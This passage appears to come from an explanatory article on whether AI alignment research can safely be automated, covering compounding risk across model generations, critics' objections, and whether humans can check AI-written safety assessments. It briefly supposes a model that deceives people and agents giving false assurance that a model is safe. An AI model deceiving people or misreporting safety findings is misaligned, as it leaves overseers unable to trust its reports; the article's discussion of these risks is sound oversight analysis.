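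Small risks also add up over many generations. Suppose each assessment leaves a 9% risk, as in the example of ten papers with a doubtful assumption. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten generations will all be safe is only about 39%. If the whole risk comes from one assumption shared by all ten generations, the chance stays at about 91%, but an error in that assumption affects every generation.

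Another critic says the plan uses untested methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, and that everyone could die if it fails. The critic adds that methods that work on weak systems may not work on a superintelligence, whose properties nobody can predict. This is a strong argument against treating success with today's models as proof, but a weaker argument that the plan must fail, because each new generation of models would give researchers some evidence about how well their methods carry over.

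Another complaint is that Bowkis and colleagues criticised the wrong plan. One reader said that many people hope AI will work out a complete theory of alignment, perhaps doing centuries of human work in a few years, instead of running safety tests on one model after another. A good theory could replace many loosely connected experiments with one argument. But somebody would still have to decide whether its assumptions held for a real system, and people might not be able to follow the theory.

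### Useful help and the final verdict

The objection applies much more strongly to letting AI decide that a system is safe than to using AI in alignment research. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction and consider their own kind of project comparatively safe to automate, because fixes are judged by tests chosen in advance. A method that makes a model less likely to invent facts is useful even if nobody can say how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

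Reaching the verdict requires someone who understands how all the evidence fits together. A reader of *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* compared company leaders and governments to the US Army officers who could not check physicists' calculation that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, and had to take their word for it. The physicists could check it themselves. If agents wrote an assessment that no human expert could follow, the experts would also have to take it on trust.

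Research by AI is easier to use safely when it finds danger than when it finds none. If an agent reports that a model deceives people in a certain situation, researchers can recreate the situation to check. A false alarm may delay a company by some months, while a false assurance could do permanent harm. Carlsmith thinks automated research would be worthwhile for such warnings alone, even if AI never became good enough to replace the best human researchers. But eventually the agents will search a new model and find nothing wrong, and people will have to decide whether the model is safe or the agents looked in the wrong places.
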